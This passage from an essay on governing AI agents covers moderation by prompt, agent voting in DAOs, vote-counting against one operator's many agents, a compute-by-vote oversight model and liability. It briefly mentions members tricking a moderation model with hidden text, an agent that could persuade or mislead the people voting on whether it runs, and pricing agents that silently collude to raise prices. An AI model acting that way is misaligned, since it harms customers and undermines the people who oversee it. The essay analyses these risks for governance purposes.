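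Suppose the tenants' forum bans threats and has a model enforce the rule. A tenant posts a threatening letter from her landlord and asks for advice, and the model removes the post. A human moderator who knew the forum would have understood why she posted the letter. The forum could add an exception for quotations, but then a landlord could threaten someone by pretending to quote. Human moderators face the same difficulty, though they can discuss a hard case and remember what they decided.

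Neumann and colleagues' technical objection is that a prompt is weaker than a rule. The model developer's instructions take priority over the forum's, and a member can trick the model with text hidden in a post. Their political objection is that moderators learn what their community needs by handling cases. If moderators stop, they lose that knowledge and may start rewriting the rules to suit the model instead of the members. Neumann and colleagues conclude that AI should only assist or supplement human decisions, because it cannot be held accountable for them.

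Their paper makes an argument without reporting an experiment, so it does not show how often these problems occur. Its claim that AI can only look backward is too strong, because a prompt can include a rule that members adopted that morning. Human moderators are also inconsistent, and many communities have too few of them. The point about responsibility is stronger, because a member who loses an account needs to appeal to someone with the authority to reconsider the decision, not ask the same model again.

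The two arrangements also fail differently when the people reviewing are too busy. On X, a note stays hidden from the public unless enough people approve it, so a bad AI note usually never appears. Under moderation by prompt, the model's decision takes effect unless a person intervenes, so a wrongly removed post stays removed. The tenants' forum could copy X's default by letting the model hide obvious spam but only flag other posts for a moderator. As with the alerts that agents could send to Wikipedia's editors, the forum would have to limit the flags to what its moderators can check. Otherwise the moderators may start approving the model's choices without checking them.

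## Should agents have a vote, and who answers for them?

On X, AI accounts write notes and people decide which ones appear. A community could go further and let agents help make its rules. The nearest real examples are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote on spending and rules over a blockchain, usually in proportion to the digital tokens they hold.

### Four positions on agents and rule-making

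The strictest position excludes agents entirely. One reason is that people live with the results of a rule. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, warn that agents already shape the conditions they act under, which leaves people less room to decide. But many people don't vote. Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025), in *DAO-AI*, cite research finding that turnout in DAOs often falls well below 10 per cent. A ban on agents also cannot stop a member from asking a chatbot how to vote.

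Agents could advise members instead of voting. Event Horizon, which runs a voting pool in the DAO of the blockchain network Arbitrum, offers its users agents that summarise forum debates. This saves reading time and leaves the decision with the member. But the agent selects what the member reads, and if most members use the same agent, its summary could determine the result of a vote.

An agent could also vote on its operator's behalf. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed this for DAOs in February 2026, according to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*. Each member's personal agent would learn their values from their past actions. Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* describes a working version, in which each agent gets a small share of the pool's voting power and follows its user's general preferences. The user can ask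 the agent for its reasons or override it.

The best argument for such agents is that following a DAO is hard work. Members have to read proposals and long forum arguments, join calls, vote on two websites and explain both votes. Event Horizon's *The mission* concludes from several dozen calls with users that people "simply don't have the time and energy to labor for free".

The main difficulty is checking what the agents do. In the forum thread *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, one participant complained that nobody knew how the agents decided or where to find their voting record, but added that the pool had done no harm in nearly a year. The override is a weak safeguard, because a member with time to check every vote would hardly need the agent. BeTrueCore, which is promoting its own system, wants people to vote for themselves with cryptographic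 protection. That could shield them from social pressure but would not give them more time.

The last position gives agents votes of their own, on the democratic principle that those bound by a rule should have a say in it. This argument holds only if an agent has interests separate from its operator's, which nobody has established. The short notes in Rehm's fishery showed that whoever writes the prompt can effectively control the agent's vote.

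### One operator with 150 agents

Suppose the tenants' forum has 100 human members and a landlord enters 150 agents. If every agent has a vote, the landlord wins by 150 to 100. With one vote per operator, the landlord has one vote in 101. The forum could also weight votes by deposit. If each tenant deposits $10 and the landlord deposits $3,000, the landlord has three-quarters of the voting power, however many agents share the deposit.

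| Counting rule | Landlord's share with 1 agent | With 150 agents | With 300 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per person or agent | 1% | 60% | 75% |
| One vote per operator | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One vote per dollar deposited | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Square root of each account's deposit | 15% | 68% | 75% |

If votes are weighted by money, copying an agent adds no voting power, but the richest member gets the most votes. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls token voting inherently plutocratic for this reason.

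The last row uses quadratic voting, which is meant to let members show how strongly they feel without letting the rich dominate. A member pays the square of the number of votes they cast, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Someone with ten identities can cast one vote from each for only 10 credits. The landlord's 150 agents could cast 150 votes for 150 credits, compared with 22,500 under one identity. Quadratic voting therefore needs reliable identities even more than voting by deposit does.

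The number of registered agents would be a poor basis for allocating votes. In *Web3 × AI Agents* (2025, updated with data to September 1, 2026), Shen, Zhang and colleagues count 530,266 registrations under one blockchain standard for agent identity, but warn that open registration inflates the number. One vote per operator is the best rule for the tenants' forum, as long as its identity checks can tell operators apart.

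### When copies vote

Copies of one agent can make a vote less reliable even when their operator is honest. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly whether a proposed rule is lawful, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If the voters are instead 101 copies of one agent with the same accuracy, and they always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time.

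Identical agents can make a group's decisions less accurate well before they form a majority. If 81 people vote independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. If 20 identical agents with the same accuracy join them, that falls to about 73 per cent. When the agents are wrong, 51 of the 81 people have to be right to outvote them, which happens only about a third of the time. Using several models helps less than one might expect. If 101 agents with the same 60 per cent accuracy are divided about equally among three models that err independently, any two models form a majority, and the group is right about 65 per cent of the time.

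Human voters are not fully independent either. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) analysed 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes from 2020 to 2023. The option a proposal's author voted for received a share of voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than a similar option the author did not choose. On proposals where others also voted, the author's own tokens explained about a third of this advantage.

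The voting site normally shows the author's vote and a running tally, so members may have followed the author. But authors may also propose what members already want, and the study cannot separate these explanations. A community that worries about imitation could hide the tally until voting ends, but this would not help with copies, which agree without seeing one another's votes.

### What blockchain organisations have tried

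Agents that vote are still rare. Shen and colleagues classified 855 blockchain projects related to AI agents and found only ten that described agents as taking part in governance. In most of the others that mentioned both agents and governance, "governance" meant that people who held the project's token could vote.

Capponi and colleagues tested a simulated voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. They gave a language model the proposal, forum comments, market data and earlier votes, and told it to choose the option that would most help the organisation's long-term growth. It picked the winning option 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.6 per cent for the average human voter. Withholding the forum comments and the running tally barely changed its score.

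Most of these votes were easy to predict, because the winning side had 94 per cent of the voting power on average. In the 156 contested votes, where the winning side had at most 60 per cent, the agent matched the outcome only 54.2 per cent of the time. Its training data may also have included some of the results. Matching the outcome does not show that an agent votes well, since a member may have good reason to oppose a popular proposal.

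The Arbitrum case involved real votes. In September 2024 the DAO lent Event Horizon's pool 7 million tokens of voting power for a year, to give members with few tokens more influence. The pool then switched to AI agents, which the original proposal had not mentioned. In May 2025 L2BEAT, an organisation that also votes in the DAO, asked members whether to keep the loan, cut it to 100,000 tokens or end it.

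L2BEAT liked the idea of agents voting but wanted members to approve it first. Its middle option would have let the experiment continue with too little voting power to swing a vote decisively. Other communities could likewise give voting agents a small, fixed share of the votes while members study their record. Anyone who lends voting power should state whether software may use it.

### A vote on whether the agent runs

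In *Resourced Authority*, a model proposed by Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme in August 2026, the people affected by an agent vote at regular intervals on whether it receives computing power. The agent itself has no vote. Each verified person has an allowance of a special currency, which they can spend either to keep the agent running or to stop it.

The model adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the result. If five supporters contribute 4 each, their strength is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100. A lone objector who contributes 36 has a strength of 6² = 36. The objector contributed more than the five supporters combined (36 compared with 20), but the supporters win because there are more of them.

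The agent needs a minimum level of support and a set lead over the opposition to start running. It needs a smaller lead to keep running, so that minor changes of opinion do not keep switching it on and off. The size of the lead determines its computing budget, up to a safety limit that no vote can raise. The chip enforces a signed licence that specifies how much computing the agent may use and when it must stop, so these limits do not depend on the agent's cooperation.

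Like quadratic voting, this formula depends on reliable identities, which Chandra and colleagues assume. If the objector could pose as nine people contributing 4 each, the opposition's strength would rise from 36 to 324. The formula can also be unfair to a minority. In the model's analysis, people contribute up to what the outcome is worth to them, so the example approves an agent that harms one person by 36 and benefits the other five by a total of 20.

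Chandra and colleagues say the model suits agents with a definable community, reversible effects and results that someone can verify, such as one that allocates a city's resources or manages a DAO's funds. They consider it a poor fit for:

- personal assistants, which serve one person
- consumer chatbots, which have no clear community and could cause catastrophic harm
- weapons and other irreversible uses, where safety rules must come first
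- trading agents that compete against others, which have no legitimate electorate

Content moderation fits the model only partly, because it is hard to verify whether a decision did harm. A company is also unlikely to adopt the model voluntarily, so a regulator would have to require it or the community would have to run the agent itself. The main unsolved problem is that the agent could persuade or mislead the people who vote on it. The model has not been tried, and it covers only one agent at a time, leaving populations of agents that share computing power to future work.

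### People, agents or both in office

Besides voting, agents could hold offices such as inspector or judge. Evans and colleagues want governments to have AI systems that check the ones used by companies and other branches of government. A labour department's system might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination. People would hold some of these roles, but Evans and colleagues doubt that regulators with spreadsheets can detect collusion among AI-assisted trading platforms.

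Almeida and colleagues call algorithms institutions because algorithms structure how people interact and who gets what. They want these "algorithmic institutions" to be democratic and argue against simply adding more software to control software. They say people must lead audits, and operators must record each agent's objectives so that responsibility can be traced to a person.

Both essays favour dividing power among several bodies, and neither presents data. They disagree about who should do the checking. Almeida and colleagues accept that machines decide faster than people can oversee, but do not explain how human-led audits would keep up. Evans and colleagues do not address the risk that an AI auditor makes the same mistakes as the system it audits, which is likely if both run on the same model. A reasonable compromise is to let software search every record and have people check a random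 sample, including cases the software cleared, before they decide on penalties.

Both essays also call for keeping people in control, but that can mean different things. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compares 698 threads, collected through February 6, from two Reddit communities that became active on January 30, 2026. It concludes that in r/openclaw, where people discuss running agents, human control meant limiting what an agent can do, through permissions, spending limits and ways to undo mistakes. In r/moltbook, where people discuss the agents' social network, it meant deciding whether to trust agents and who is responsible for what they say.

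The evidence for these meanings is thin. Software sorted the threads into three topics by the words they contained, and one analyst then gave each topic a theme, such as "Human Control/Oversight". The most typical words in the shared topics included "help", "thanks" and "post", but not "control", "oversight" or "trust". The study shows that the two communities discussed different things, but it doesn't clearly show what either meant by human control. A community that wants people in control should therefore write down who may stop an agent, which actions need approval and who answers for its posts.

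### Who pays when many agents cause the harm?

Recording objectives helps most when one agent causes the harm. In the earlier example of Ash, Birch and Cedar, whose agents silently raised the price of a software licence from 60 to 75, each agent's record would contain only a lawful instruction to maximise profit. Customers bought 12 licences a week at the higher price, so they overpaid by 180 a week.

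| Who might pay | Reason | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | It profits, sets the goal and can switch the agent off | Its own agent may have done nothing wrong by itself |
| Developer | It can fix a flaw in every agent that runs on its model | It may not see the market or the operators' instructions |
| Platform | It sees all the trades and can change the rules | It may exclude small operators to reduce its risk, and on the open internet there may be no platform |

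Current law only partly settles who answers for harm caused by AI agents. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars those who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. Customers would still have to prove that a particular defendant's system contributed to the harm.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim the whole loss from any one of several liable firms. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not a purely financial loss such as an inflated price. In both places, a breach of competition law generally requires some agreement or coordination between firms, so sellers whose agents separately learned to match prices may not have broken any rule.

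If a court did find the three sellers liable, it would have to decide how much each should pay. Customers overpaid by 180 a week, but the sellers' combined profits rose by only 90 because they sold fewer licences, so giving up the extra profit would cover half of the overpayment. If each seller owed a third of the 180 and Cedar went bankrupt, customers would lose 60. Making each seller liable for the whole sum would protect customers from that loss, but with hundreds of operators it could leave the richest operator paying for harm its agent barely contributed to. Insurance, which the Cooperative AI Foundation recommends, could spread the cost if every operator had to buy it.

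It would make sense for operators to pay first, since they profit and can change their agents' instructions. The platform should share the cost if its records showed the pattern and it did nothing. The developer should share it if the same fault appears in agents with very different instructions. Investigators could test for this by rerunning the market with other models and instructions, if the platform kept the records.

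For a single agent, *Resourced Authority* proposes that the company deploying it post a bond and lose the money if an approved run does verified harm. In return, the company can owe no more than the bond as long as the agent stays within its approved limits. If the bond is $10,000 and the harm is $50,000, the victims bear the other $40,000. The bond also pays only people who spent some of their allowance to oppose the agent, so a tenant who never heard about the vote would get nothing.
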